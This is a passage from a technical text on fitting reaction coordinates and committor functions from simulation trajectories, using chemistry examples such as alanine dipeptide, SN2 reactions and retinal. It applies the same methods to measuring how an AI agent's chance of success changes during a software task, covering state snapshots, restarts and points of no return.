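Repeating the calculation with a different order parameter can reveal poor sampling. The true probability does not depend on this choice, so if one calculation gives 0.000001 and another 0.0001, at least one has sampled badly. Missing a rare kind of state usually makes the estimate too low, so the higher estimate deserves more attention, though a lucky draw can also make it too high. Agreement is weaker evidence of good sampling, because both order parameters may leave out the same variable.

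## Learning the reaction coordinate from trajectories

Trying a different order parameter can reveal that the old one sampled badly, but we still need to find a better one. The runs contain much of the information needed to do this. Every restarted run begins at a known state and ends in A or B, so thousands of restarts produce a list of starting states and their outcomes. A function fitted to this list estimates the committor and can serve as the next order parameter.

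### Measuring the committor of one state

The direct way to estimate a state's committor q is to start n runs from the state and divide the number that reach B by n. If q is 0.5, a hundred runs give a standard error of 0.05. Pigeon, Stoltz and Lelièvre (2026) point out in *Approximating committor functions* that the number of runs needed for a given relative error grows in proportion to 1/q. A 10% relative error at q = 0.001 takes about 100,000 runs for that one state.

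Even moderate committors take a lot of computation to measure for many states. *Learning reaction coordinates via cross-entropy minimization* (Mori, Okazaki and colleagues, 2020) measured the committors of 2,000 states of alanine dipeptide, a small molecule with a protein-like backbone that chemists often use as a test case. Each state took 100 runs, for a total of 200,000, which was feasible because each run lasted only a picosecond.

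### The histogram test

Chemists use measured committors to check a proposed reaction coordinate. They collect many states with the same coordinate value, usually the one at which the committor should be 0.5, measure the committor of each, and plot a histogram. If the coordinate determines the committor, the committors cluster around 0.5. If the histogram is flat or has peaks near 0 and 1, states with the same coordinate value have very different chances of reaching B.

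Some of the spread is only noise from the limited number of runs. With N runs per state, a measured mean μ and a measured standard deviation σ_H, the standard deviation of the true committors is approximately

σ = √(σ_H² − μ(1 − μ)/N)

If every state had a committor of exactly 0.5, committors estimated from ten runs per state would still have a standard deviation of 0.16. A measured standard deviation of 0.20 therefore corresponds to a true standard deviation of about 0.12.

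The test is necessary because a variable can separate A from B perfectly and still predict poorly which one the system will reach from a state in between. In alanine dipeptide, for example, two backbone angles, φ and ψ, completely distinguish the two stable shapes that Mori and colleagues studied. But states with committors near 0.5 were scattered over the map of φ and ψ, and no clear line separated states likely to reach A from states likely to reach B. Earlier work had found that a third angle also matters.

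### Likelihood maximization

The histogram test can reject a coordinate but cannot suggest another. In 2006, Peters and Trout introduced a method that compares many candidates using the outcomes of single runs. It treats each run as the toss of a coin whose chance of success depends on the starting state. The user chooses candidate variables x₁, x₂ and so on, combines them into a score r, and converts the score into a committor:

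r = a₀ + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + …
q = 1/(1 + e^(−r))

A score of 0 corresponds to a committor of 0.5, and each additional point multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.7. The likelihood L is the probability that the model assigns to the outcomes that actually occurred. Its logarithm is

ln L = sum of ln q over the runs that reached B
  + sum of ln(1 − q) over the runs that did not

The program adjusts the coefficients a₀, a₁, a₂ … to maximize ln L. The resulting r is the best reaction coordinate this combination of variables can provide.

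Suppose an evaluator restarts the rewriting agent once from each of 400 states, all with the same number of steps left.

| Passing tests | Design | Restarts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | test by test | 100 | 10 |
| 150 | test by test | 100 | 25 |
| 100 | sound | 100 | 50 |
| 150 | sound | 100 | 75 |

The odds of success in the four rows are 1/9, 1/3, 1 and 3. Fifty more passing tests triple the odds, and a sound design multiplies them by nine. Let x₁ be 0 for 100 tests and 1 for 150, and let x₂ be 0 for test-by-test code and 1 for a sound design. Taking logarithms of the odds gives

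r = −2.20 + 1.10x₁ + 2.20x₂

These coefficients reproduce all four success rates exactly, so no others can give a higher likelihood. A sound design raises this coordinate as much as 100 additional tests do.

Comparing models by ln L also shows what each variable contributes. ln L is −269.2 with no variables, −260.8 with the test count alone, −225.1 with the design alone, and −214.3 with both. A common criterion requires each extra variable to raise ln L by at least ½ ln n, where n is the number of outcomes. Here the threshold is 3.0, so both variables belong in the model. With the test count alone, the model would predict a 50% chance for every state with 150 tests, but the histogram test would show two peaks, at 25% and 75%.

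The fit can use only the states from which runs were restarted. The later states of a successful run are in the data only because the run succeeded, so counting them as further successes would bias the fit. A fit to successful runs alone would give every state a committor of 1. The failed shooting moves of transition path sampling are therefore valuable for the fit, although they are not part of the path ensemble. The fit also tolerates some errors in path sampling. If the acceptance rule is slightly wrong, as in the original aimless shooting, the program restarts from some states too often, but each restart still succeeds with probability equal to the committor of its starting state.

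### A variable that is useless alone

Leitold, Mundy and colleagues (2022), in *Solvent reaction coordinate for an SN2 reaction*, applied likelihood maximization to the displacement of chloromethane's chlorine atom by a chloride ion in water. The traditional coordinate is the difference between the two carbon–chlorine distances. They also tried a measure of how the surrounding water shifts the electric charge on the reacting atoms, compared with the average at the same stage of the reaction.

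By itself, the charge measure was almost useless, with ln L = −2743.2 against −1257.5 for the distances. This is unsurprising, because a deviation from the average doesn't show which stage the reaction has reached. Together, the two variables scored −1178.2, a gain of 79 over the distances alone, and the criterion required a gain of about 4. Someone who ranked the variables one at a time would have discarded the charge measure.

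A third variable, the position of the carbon atom relative to the plane of its three hydrogen atoms, raised the score again, to −1159.5, but did not clearly improve the histogram test. The distances alone gave a fairly flat histogram for 170 states. Adding the charge measure clearly improved it, but adding the third variable brought no clear further improvement. Leitold and colleagues explain that the fit used shooting points, which lie mostly close to the barrier, where the third variable is informative. The histogram test also included states far from the barrier that had the same coordinate value. A likelihood score therefore measures how well a coordinate predicts outcomes for the states in the sample, which may not be the states where it will later be used.

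### Least squares with forward flux data

Forward flux sampling provides estimated committors as a by-product, and Borrero and Escobedo used them in 2007 to fit a reaction coordinate by least squares. The estimates start at the last interface. If 5 of 20 trials from a state there reach B, its estimated committor is 0.25. The program then moves back one interface. If 4 of 20 trials from an earlier state succeed, and arrive at states with estimates of 0.25, 0.25, 0.10 and 0, the earlier state's estimate is 0.60/20 = 0.03. The program works back in this way to the first interface, then chooses the coefficients that minimise

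sum of (estimated committor − model committor)²

The method needs only forward runs, so it works for systems like the genetic toggle switch. But it needs several trials per stored state, and errors at later interfaces carry over into the estimates at earlier ones. Fitting by squared error also gives little weight to small committors. Predicting 0.001 for a state whose committor is 0.00001 adds only about 0.000001 to the sum of squared errors, although the prediction is 100 times too high.

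Mori and colleagues put measured committors into the likelihood formula instead of using squared errors, counting each state as a fractional success. When every state has the same number of runs, this is the coin-toss likelihood divided by that number. They had 90 candidate variables, the sines and cosines of 45 angles, and a fit with that many coefficients can easily fit noise. They added a penalty on large coefficients and tested each penalty strength on 1,000 states left out of the fit. As the penalty grew, the error on the fitted states rose steadily, while the error on the left-out states fell and then rose. They chose a strength near where that second error was lowest.

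### A network that chooses its next starting states

In the methods so far, somebody has to list the variables and the score has to be a weighted sum. Jung, Covino and Hummer (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Assists Discovery of Reaction Coordinates and Mechanisms*, replace the sum with a neural network, which can represent much more complicated functions, and let the network direct the sampling. Their loop starts with definitions of A and B, one run that connects them, and a network with random settings:

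1. Make a two-way shooting move from a state on the current successful run.
2. Record the state and the two outcomes. If the halves connect A and B, accept or reject the new run by the usual rule for unequal selection probabilities.
3. Retrain the network on all the outcomes so far, successes and failures, by maximizing the same likelihood.
4. Pick the next state from the current run with probability proportional to γ²/(r² + γ²), where r is the network's score and γ sets how widely the choices spread.

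The selection probability is highest at r = 0, where the committor is 0.5. Two runs from a state with committor q end on opposite sides with probability 2q(1 − q), which is at most one half. This probability includes connections in both directions, because a reversible run from B to A, read backwards, is a run from A to B.

They first tested the loop on an artificial system with 42 variables, of which only two affected the transition. Close to half of the trials produced a transition, averaged over ten independent runs. To find out which inputs mattered, they replaced each one with random numbers and recorded how much worse the predictions became. The predictions became noticeably worse only when they replaced one of the two relevant variables. A search over simple formulas then produced r = (3.32x + 1.24y)·e^(2.92xy), which closely matched the exact committor.

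For a shape change of alanine dipeptide in water, one backbone angle dominated the network's roughly 1,500 inputs. For a lithium ion and a chloride ion separating in salt water, no input dominated. Most of the ten highest-ranked inputs described other ions nearby. The distance between the two separating ions never ranked among the most important inputs, although it defines A and B, but formulas built from the top ten failed to reproduce the committor until Jung and colleagues added it. An importance ranking of this kind can therefore miss a variable that a short formula needs. In this case, perhaps other inputs carried much the same information as the distance, so scrambling it alone did little harm.

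They directly measured the committor of a predicted halfway state in each of the two molecular systems and got 0.46 from 10,000 runs for the peptide and 0.53 from 1,000 runs for the ions. Both are close to the predicted 0.5, but they test the network only at the halfway point, where it had the most data.

The loop also works with other ways of choosing states. In *Combining transition path sampling with data-driven collective variables*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use a network to compress each state into a few variables instead of estimating the committor. They then divide the density of successful starting points by the density of all starting points, and restart most often where this ratio is high. If the compressed variables are uninformative, the method becomes ordinary two-way shooting, so a poor network lowers efficiency but does not distort the paths.

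### Which fits need reversible motion

The simulations that Jung and colleagues run "backwards" are ordinary forward simulations with reversed initial velocities, so each outcome is a valid random sample of which state the system reaches first, even if the motion is irreversible. Reversibility matters only when the program joins a backward and a forward simulation into one trajectory and picks later starting states from it.

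Other methods avoid running trajectories all the way to A or B. Pigeon and colleagues review these methods and sort them by the property of the committor each one uses. One property is that a state's committor equals the average committor a short time later, counting 1 for runs that have reached B and 0 for those that have reached A. A program can search for a function with this property using runs much shorter than a whole transition. This approach works for any Markov process and any selection of starting states that covers the transition.

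However, the program needs at least two independent runs from each state. Suppose a state leads with equal probability to a state with committor 0.2 or one with committor 0.4, so its own committor is 0.3. A single run gives a value 0.1 above or below 0.3, so the squared difference is 0.01 even for a perfect function. If the program multiplies the differences from two independent runs, the product averages zero, as it should.

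When the motion is reversible, one long run is enough to learn the committor, because among all functions that are 0 in A and 1 in B, the committor has the smallest average squared change over a fixed interval. This holds only if the states occur with their equilibrium frequencies, so the run has to visit the rare states between A and B often enough.

| What the fit uses | Reversible motion needed? | Starting states |
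|---|---|---|
| Final outcomes of runs | No | Any that cover the transition |
| Estimates from forward flux sampling | No | States stored at the interfaces |
| Average over a short interval | No | Any that cover the transition, with two runs from each |
| Smallest change along a long run | Yes | States at their equilibrium frequencies |
| The equation of motion | No | Any that cover the transition |

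The methods in the last row fit a function by checking directly whether it satisfies the differential equation for the committor. They require a known equation of motion, so they cannot be used for an AI agent. The methods in the fourth row cannot be used either, because agent runs are irreversible. Those in the first three rows can be used if the state includes the remaining budget.

### Comparing the objectives

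Pigeon and colleagues' own method follows a short run step by step and uses the recorded random pushes to calculate how much the committor should have changed, so one run per state is enough. They compared it with the others on a standard two-dimensional landscape whose committor they could compute accurately by other means.

The new method was slightly more accurate than the three that require reversible motion when all were given the same 16,000 states from an equilibrium simulation. Fitting the logarithm of the committor improved its accuracy further, because this gives more weight to states near A and B. The new method was clearly more accurate than the method with two runs per state when both used the same amount of computation, probably because the two-run method uses only the first and last state of each run. The reported results are for the best of 100 networks trained for each setting,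 and the competing methods were not fully tuned, so the small differences may not carry over to other problems.

The more useful result for rare events comes from a loop that combines this fit with adaptive multilevel splitting. The loop begins with short runs near A and B, fits a rough committor, uses it as the order parameter for splitting, and refits on all the runs this produces. They tried the loop on a landscape with a Z-shaped route, the kind on which any straight-line measure of progress fails. It converged after four rounds. They then estimated the transition probability with three order parameters, repeating each calculation ten times with 100 runs:

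| Order parameter | Estimated probability (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|
| Straight line from A to B | 0.34 ± 0.66 |
| Learned committor | 4.4 ± 1.1 |
| Accurate committor | 5.6 ± 1.0 |

Splitting is unbiased with any order parameter, but in ten repetitions the straight-line order parameter gave an estimate 16 times too low. The learned committor removed nearly all of this error without prior knowledge of the route. However, each round also included runs from B back to A. A finished agent task has no such runs, so an evaluator would lack half of the training data.

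### A formula for the committor of retinal

*A Machine-Learned Symbolic Committor for a Chemical Reaction* (Töpfer, Lazzeri and colleagues, 2026) applies a later version of Jung and colleagues' loop to retinal, the light-detecting molecule in the eye, to study how it twists around one of its double bonds without light. The barrier is about 40 times the thermal energy, so the committor is almost 0 on one side and almost 1 on the other. A model that only locates the boundary between the two sides would predict most outcomes correctly but reveal little about how the molecule crosses it.

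They therefore spread the starting states over a wide range of scores instead of concentrating them near 0.5. Of 32,727 runs, 9.1% were transitions. A higher share was possible, but the runs would have been more alike, and the network would have learned less about the early and late stages. They then measured the committors of 442 states from a separate calculation, using 200 two-way shots for each. The network was accurate for committors between 0.02 and 0.98. Outside that range, so few runs reached the other side that the measurements themselves were unreliable.

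Four angles around the double bond mattered. The best formula with two of them was r = −5.76(cos θ₁ + cos θ₂), which gives a committor of about 0.00001 when both angles are zero, as in the initial shape. Adding the other two angles in a nonlinear formula reduced the fitting error by just 8%, but only the longer formula captured the actual sequence. One angle turns almost halfway while the other hardly moves, then the other turns, and then the first completes its turn. In the shorter formula, both turn together. Töpfer and colleagues conclude that the fitting error does not reliably show whether a formula has the right mechanism.

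Their model is limited because it uses only the positions of the atoms. A crossing takes about 0.13 picoseconds, too short for the atoms' velocities to settle, so two states with the same positions but different velocities may have different chances of crossing.

### Generating starting states

In all these loops, the next starting state comes from an earlier run, so successive runs are correlated. Negedly and colleagues avoid this correlation by training a second network to produce molecular configurations with committors near 0.5. The program shoots forward and backward in time from each configuration and weights the successful runs to correct for the choice of starting states. Because the configurations are independent, all the runs can be done in parallel.

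They tested the method on a two-dimensional model with two routes and on a chain of seven particles. In both, the distribution of successful runs approached the correct one with orders of magnitude fewer trials than ordinary transition path sampling needed. This comparison leaves out the computation used to train the networks. The weighting also requires a formula for how often each configuration occurs at equilibrium, and no such formula exists for the toggle switch or for an agent's half-finished work.

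### What the outcomes have to contain

All of these fits depend on the difference between states that lead to success and states that lead to failure. In the logistic model, one run from a state with committor q provides information q(1 − q) about the score r, so a run from a state with q = 0.00001 provides 25,000 times less than a run from a state with q = 0.5. If every run fails, the likelihood is highest when the committor is zero everywhere, and no variable looks better than any other. The short-interval method has the same weakness, since a function that is zero everywhere satisfies its condition until some run reaches B.

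A few successes are not enough either. Suppose 1,000 restarts produce three successes, and a candidate variable divides the states into two equal halves. Even if all three successes fall in the same half, ln L rises by only 2.1, and the criterion requires ½ ln 1000, or about 3.5. The variable can pass with as few as five successes, if all fall in the same half. But if 20 such variables are tested on five successes and none has any effect, there is about a 70% chance that at least one will pass by luck. The main protection against this is to check the fit on runs that were not used to produce it, as Mori and colleagues did.

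The fits also cannot find a variable that is not among the inputs, such as whether a program's design is sound when nobody has recorded it. The histogram test may then show that a variable is missing, provided that the tested states include both sound and unsound designs, but not which variable it is. Giving a network the complete state avoids the choice of variables but requires far more data. Jung and colleagues expected data to be scarce, so they used chemical knowledge to choose the inputs even for their small systems.

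Routes that no run has taken remain unknown for the same reason. Jung and colleagues suggest training two networks independently and checking how well each predicts the outcomes of the other's runs. Poor predictions would indicate that the networks had learned different mechanisms. Starting more runs far from the barrier also helps to find other routes. Negedly and colleagues' generating network depends heavily on which routes appear in its initial data, and they expect this problem to grow with the size of the system. If every successful attempt at the rewriting task so far has translated the program by hand, a fitted committor will still produce an estimate for a state in which the agent is building an automatic translator. The data would contain no outcomes that could show whether that estimate is right.

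## What a set of successful paths reveals

A committor gives the chance of success from each state, but *Computing committors via Mahalanobis diffusion maps with enhanced sampling data* (2022) points out that it does not by itself show how the transition happens. Two quite different routes to B can pass through states with the same committor value. The ensemble of successful paths shows the routes, and Zuckerman and Russo consider it fair to say that the distribution of trajectories is the mechanism.

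Allen and colleagues found that a genetic toggle switch flips about 45 times more often when both protein pairs can attach to the DNA at once than when only one can. The successful paths show why. In the faster switch, most states with a committor of one half have both pairs attached, so both genes are off and hardly any protein of either kind is left. The slower switch can't enter such a state. When a new pair of the scarce protein forms, the DNA is usually occupied, and the new pair can't attach until the other detaches by chance.

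### Where runs turn back, and how long successes take

In the seven-stage calculation for the slower switch, 75% of the runs that left A turned back before the second interface and another 20% before the third. About one in 4,400 reached the last interface before B, and a third of those then flipped.

These counts depend on where the user put the interfaces. Valeriani and colleagues describe a finer measurement, the average time that a run leaving A spends at each value of any chosen variable, whether or not the run succeeds. For each stage, the program multiplies the average time per trial by the probability of reaching that stage, then adds the results. Suppose trials from the 100-test interface of the rewriting task spend 60 steps on average repairing one module, and one attempt in 50 gets that far. This stage then contributes 1.2 steps per attempt. Without the multiplication, the program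 would greatly overestimate the time an ordinary attempt spends on that module.

Some processes have no states with a committor of one half. In the five-stage example, the committor jumps from 0.1 to 1 at the end of the last stage. For an agent, listing the steps where the committor rises most may be more useful.

Successful crossings are usually very short compared with the wait before them. *Transition Path Theory from Biased Simulations* (Bartolucci, Orioli and Faccioli, 2018) reports that a protein's folding event itself takes a few microseconds, while the average wait for it ranges from fractions of a millisecond to minutes. Similarly, the agent that succeeds once per 80 million steps on average does so in an attempt of at most 1,000 steps.

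The lengths of successful attempts are also evidence about whether the step budget is large enough. If many of them finish in the last 50 steps of the budget, other attempts probably ran out of steps just before finishing, and a larger budget would help. If they all finish by step 600, extra steps would probably add little, at least on the routes already found.

### Collecting the paths

In forward flux sampling, the program records which stored state each trial started from, so it can trace every arrival in B back to A. *Reaction coordinates for the flipping of genetic switches* (2007) notes that the resulting collection of paths is correctly weighted. If 30 of 100 arrivals used an automatic translator, an estimated 30% of successful paths take that route.

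In weighted ensemble, each walker carries its history, and a route's share of the successes is its share of the successful weight. Suppose three successful walkers with a weight of 0.0001 each translated the program by hand, and twelve with a weight of 0.000005 each wrote a translator. Although 80% of the successful walkers wrote a translator, those that worked by hand hold 83% of the successful weight, and an evaluator would see about 83% of successes done by hand in a very long direct simulation.

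In transition path sampling, a route's share is the fraction of paths in the chain that follow it, counting the repeats after rejected moves. This chain can't show where runs turn back, but the chains in transition interface sampling can, because they include failed runs.

### Five hundred successes, three ancestors

The paths collected by forward flux sampling or weighted ensemble often share their early parts. Suppose an evaluator stores 200 states at the first interface of the rewriting task, and the final stage produces 500 finished programs. Tracing them back leads to only three of the 200 states:

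| Ancestor at the first interface | Approach | Successful descendants |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | by hand | 310 |
| State 2 | by hand | 140 |
| State 3 | automatic translator | 50 |

The estimated share of translators is 10%, but this rests on only three independent choices, because the agents chose their approach before the first interface. One of the three choices was a translator, so the usual 95% interval for the true share runs from about 1% to 91%. Treating the 500 successes as independent would give a standard error of only 1.3 percentage points. The effective number of choices is even lower than three, because the families of successes descended from them are so unequal in size. Two successes picked at random have a 47% chance of sharing an ancestor, the same as if there were 2.1 families of equal size.

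The same applies to the completion probability. Treating the 500 successes as independent would give a relative error of 4.5%. But if those three states were the only promising ones among the 200, the first stage could easily have found one or five instead, and the relative error is about 58%.

Successful runs may descend from only a few of the states at the first interface even when the others were just as promising, because some families die out by luck at every stage. In the five-stage example with 200 trials per stage, all 20 states at the first interface are equally promising, but the roughly 20 successful runs descend from only six or seven of them on average. The evaluator can check whether the states that left no descendants were poor by running more trials from them.

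The number of ancestors to count also depends on the question. If the 500 successes pass through 90 different states at the last interface, they provide much more evidence about how agents fix the last few tests than about how they begin, although all 90 states are versions of three programs. A transition path chain that never replaces its opening steps has one ancestor, however many runs it contains. Ten independent calculations with three ancestors each would give the evaluator 30 ancestors.

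### The reactive current

*Transition path theory* describes successful runs without listing them one by one. Its central quantity is the *reactive current*, which is how often the system moves from one state to another as part of a successful crossing. For a move from state i to state j, it is

f(i→j) = q⁻(i) × π(i) × P(i→j) × q⁺(j)

Here π(i) is the probability of finding the system in state i, P(i→j) is the probability that its next step leads to j, and q⁺ is the committor. The *backward committor* q⁻ is the probability that the system was in A more recently than in B. The product therefore counts only moves by runs that came from A and will go on to B.

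A run may go back and forth between two states many times before it moves on. To cancel out these back-and-forth moves, users subtract f(j→i) from f(i→j) and keep the result if it is positive. According to *Extending Transition Path Theory* (2020), users can find the dominant routes from this *effective current*.

Suppose two lanes connect A and B, with one stop halfway along each. At each step, a system in A or B has a 1% chance of entering each lane and otherwise stays put. Something pushes it clockwise. From the stop in the upper lane it goes to B with probability 0.9 and to A with probability 0.1, and in the lower lane these probabilities are reversed. The system spends 49% of its time in A, so the reactive current is

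- upper lane: 1 × 0.49 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.0044 per step
- lower lane: 1 × 0.49 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0005 per step

and the upper lane carries 90% of the successes. *Statistical Analysis of Tipping Pathways in Agent-Based Models* (2021) obtains the mean duration of a successful run by dividing the probability of being on one by the transition rate. In the lane example this gives 0.0098/0.0049 = 2 steps, while the average wait is about 100.

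The formula is simpler for an agent because every attempt begins at the start and stops when it succeeds, so q⁻ is always 1. *Extending Transition Path Theory* covers processes with a finite duration, in which the current can change from step to step. For an agent, the current from i to j at step n is the probability that an attempt moves from i to j at that step and later succeeds. An evaluator can estimate it by adding up the weights of the successful histories that contain the move. An agent never visits the same state twice, so the evaluator first has to group states into stages, such as "has chosen a design" and "compiles".

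### Different routes there and back

In the lane example, a system returning from B to A enters each lane equally often, but 90% of the successful returns use the lower lane. The usual route differs between the two directions even though the rates are equal.

This cannot happen in a system with detailed balance, where each successful path from A to B occurs as often as its exact reverse. The backward committor is then 1 − q⁺, as *From high-dimensional committors to reactive insights* (2024) explains. At the upper stop, q⁺ is 0.9, so detailed balance would require q⁻ to be 0.1. It is 0.5, because the system arrives there equally often from A and from B.

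The toggle switch behaves similarly. Its two proteins follow identical rules, so it flips at the same rate in both directions. Valeriani and colleagues nevertheless report that the forward and reverse paths of such switches can form a cycle. Singh and Limmer (*Reactive path ensembles within nonequilibrium steady-states*, 2025) studied a chain molecule attached at one end as it folds and unfolds in a flowing liquid, and also found that persistent currents change the paths.

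The forward and reverse paths often still meet somewhere. *Non-equilibrium transitions in multiscale systems with a bifurcating slow manifold* (2017) describes a typical "figure-eight", in which the two paths cross at the pass between A and B but differ on both sides of it, when there is a single lowest pass. If there are several passes, the paths may share only their end points.

Crossing times can reveal the asymmetry even when the routes are hidden. Under detailed balance, successful crossings take equally long in both directions, even if the waits before them differ greatly. *Precisely controlled colloids* (2024) tested this symmetry on tiny particles and found that it can fail when something drives the system in circles. In the two-lane model of *Asymmetry of forward/backward transition times as a non-equilibrium measure of complexity* (2020), a particle that circulates clockwise mostly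 goes forward along the slow lane and back along the fast one, so its forward crossings take longer. The times are equal only at the one parameter setting that gives equilibrium.

Chemists can therefore learn how a protein folds by watching it unfold, but only at equilibrium. An evaluator who makes prepared states by deleting parts of a finished program relies on the same idea without the equilibrium that justifies it.

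### What successes look like and what causes them

Suppose 95% of successful attempts at the rewriting task begin by reading the documentation. This tells us nothing about whether reading it helps, because 95% of failed attempts may begin the same way. The comparison needs the share among all attempts:

P(success given the feature) / P(success) = share among successes / share among all attempts

If the agent wrote a translator in 10% of successful attempts but only 0.1% of all attempts, then attempts with a translator succeeded 100 times as often as the average attempt. An evaluator who kept only the successful attempts could not calculate this.

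Even a ratio of 100 does not show that the translator caused the success. Perhaps agents write one only after studying the whole program carefully, and the success comes from that study. An evaluator can also credit the wrong step. If an agent fixes a fault at step 400 and runs the tests at step 450, the number of passing tests that the evaluator sees jumps at step 450, even though the agent made the improvement at step 400.

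Allen and colleagues met this difficulty in the model of up and down sites on a grid, where they slid rows of the grid past one another to imitate a flowing material. Their review reports that the rate of switching to the mostly-up state first rose and then fell as the rows slid faster. Comparing the states with a committor of one half at different speeds did not explain why. So they made the rows slide in random directions, which was meant to stop the flow from tearing clusters apart, and the rate no longer fell at high speeds.

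They suspected that the flow causes the rise at low speeds by pushing clusters together. Halfway states all have the same chance of success, so if nearby up sites help a cluster grow, halfway states with many of them should have a smaller main cluster. They found this pattern along the direction of flow but not across it, which supports the explanation, though less directly than changing the rules did.

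Singh and Limmer tested cause and effect in a simpler system, a particle that moves at random between two wells. They added a weak force at various angles to the direction in which the committor rises fastest, and estimated each crossing rate from 6,000 runs. Pushing in that direction made crossings 3.9 times as frequent, pushing the opposite way made them a quarter as frequent, and pushing at right angles made almost no difference. So for weak forces, the committor predicts which pushes will change the rate.

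An evaluator can't push an agent's run in the direction of its committor, but can change a single step. For example, they can restart many attempts from snapshots taken just before the agent decides whether to write a translator, then require a translator in half of the attempts and forbid one in the other half. If both halves succeed equally often, the translator was probably only a sign that the attempt was already going well.

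## Restarting an agent's run from the middle

Forward flux sampling, weighted ensemble and the forward-only shooting move all restart runs from the middle, and so does the experiment that requires a translator in half of the attempts. This is easy in a molecular simulation because the program only has to copy a list of positions and velocities. But an agent's state is stored in several places, and the evaluator may not control all of them.

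### The state of an agent

An agent consists of a language model and a *harness*, the program that sends the model its context, runs the commands the model writes and adds the results to the context. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL*, define a sufficient state as one that captures everything relevant to the future, including the environment, the history the model can see and the number of steps left. They write h(s) for the probability of eventual success from such a state, which is the committor.

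For an agent, the state includes:

- the conversation so far, which the model reads before each step
- any notes that the harness keeps elsewhere and may show the model later
- files, including installed packages outside the project folder
- running processes, such as a test server
- outside services, such as a database or a website
- the remaining budget

If a second model plays a customer whom the agent is helping, that model's context belongs to the state too.

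Each step consists of a message sampled from the model and the environment's response. The harness may also summarise older parts of the context. A is still the start of the task, but B depends on how the evaluator grades the work. If only the final submission counts, B contains the runs that submit a program passing all the tests. An agent that has a working program at step 600 can still break it before submitting.

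A restart is valid only if the snapshot holds everything that affects the future. Otherwise, the fraction of trials that succeed estimates the success probability of a different process. Suppose that an evaluator restores the files but not the conversation, and that this halves the agent's chance of completing the stage after each restart. A five-stage calculation has four restarts, so its estimate of the completion probability will be one-sixteenth of the true value.

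Snapshots also have to be taken between turns. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model may issue several commands in one message. The model is then committed to all of them, so the computer's state partway through has no matching conversation from which the model could continue.

As in forward flux sampling, each restart needs new random numbers. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) instead keeps the original random seed in its snapshots and changes the simulated customer's reply after a restart.

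### What a snapshot can restore

Saving the conversation and the step count is simple. Modern file systems can save files by recording just the blocks that have changed since the last snapshot. Running processes are harder to save because the snapshot has to include their memory. Liu, Wang and colleagues avoid this by forbidding background processes and running every command to completion. Everything that lasts from one turn to the next is then on the disk, so a snapshot of the whole disk and the conversation is enough.

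Outside services cause the most trouble. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a system for managing agents' snapshots, records how to undo each change an agent makes to a database. Before the agent deletes or alters a row, Planarian saves the old version, and when the agent adds a row, Planarian records which one to delete. To return to a snapshot, it undoes the changes in reverse order. It rejects requests that it can't undo, and the method works only if nobody else changes the agent's part of the database in the meantime.

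| Part of the state | How to restore it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and notes | Save the text | The harness has to reload exactly what the model would have seen |
| Files | Snapshot of the whole disk | A copy of the project folder alone misses installed packages |
| Processes | Save their memory, or forbid background processes | Some tasks need a running server |
| Outside services | Undo each change in reverse order | Does not work for every request, or for parallel copies |
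| Budget | Save the step count | The count has to continue after the restart |

Undoing changes lets an evaluator run trials one after another from the same state, which works for forward flux sampling. But two copies of the agent can't work on the same database at once without interfering with each other. Planarian therefore disconnects a copied agent from such a service unless the service can create separate branches. Weighted ensemble, which runs many walkers in parallel, would need a separate copy of the database for each walker.

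Planarian also keeps the conversation when it restores the computer, so the agent's failed attempts stay in its context. This is useful for getting the task done but is a mistake when measuring a committor, because the tenth trial would start with nine failures in its context.

Taking snapshots need not slow an agent much. Guo and colleagues took a snapshot after every command on nine system administration tasks, which added 1% to the completion time. On 16 software configuration tasks, the increase was less than 3%. Conventional full snapshots added 20% and 59% on the same two sets. Planarian added 3% on 50 database tasks, where it also had to record the corrections.

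These figures come from replaying recorded runs with the original delays while the model was writing. Planarian takes most of its snapshots during those delays, so a faster model would increase the overhead. Each restart also makes the model process the saved conversation again, although Nakash and colleagues point out that servers may be able to reuse earlier work when several runs begin with identical text.

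### Measuring an agent's committor

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how an agent's committor changes during a run. Their agent used the language model Qwen3.6-27B and had 100 steps to solve each of 150 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues with tests for checking whether a fix works.

They first ran the agent eight times on each task, and 68% of the 1,200 runs succeeded. All eight runs succeeded on 77 tasks and failed on 28. They then selected failed runs from the 21 tasks with two to six successes, because these runs had a reasonable chance of success at the start and lost it during the run.

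They had not saved snapshots during these runs, so they had to rebuild the intermediate states:

1. Start a fresh copy of the task's computer environment and repeat the recorded commands in order.
2. After each command, compare the output and the changed files with the record. Ignore differences in harmless details such as times and temporary file names, and drop the run if anything else differs.
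3. Save an image of the environment at the start, every five steps up to step 50, every ten steps after that, and just before the last step.
4. From each saved state, give the agent the recorded conversation up to that point, a new random seed and only the steps that were left. Let it finish, and run the task's tests on the result.
5. Repeat step 4 eight times. The fraction of successes estimates the committor.

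Where the estimate fell sharply between two saved steps, they tested the steps in between to locate the drop, then raised the number of continuations to 32 for the step on each side of the largest drop. The study covered 47 failed runs and used 15,576 continuations, about 331 per run.

They report each fraction with a *Wilson interval*, a range of probabilities that are consistent with the observed count. Unlike the error formula for direct simulation, it still gives a useful answer when every run fails. After n failures and no successes, the upper limit at 95% confidence is

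z²/(n + z²), with z = 1.645

If all 24 attempts from a step fail, the upper limit on the success rate is 10%. Shen and colleagues call a step the *point of no return* when this limit is below 15%. One success in 24 raises the limit to about 17%, so the step doesn't qualify. All 47 runs had a point of no return.

However, a committor below 15% may still be far from zero. Showing in the same way that a committor is below 0.00001 would take about 270,000 continuations, all of which would have to fail. The procedure also certifies one step at a time, without checking every later step. In one run, the procedure certified step 76 as the point of no return, but the fitted curve still drops by about 0.21 at step 98, so the agent apparently had a better than 15% chance of success about 20 steps after the certified point.

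### How failed runs lose their chance

The largest drop in the committor usually came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came no later than the agent's first edit to the program. In 81% of cases, the agent was only reading something at that step, compared with 75% of all steps.

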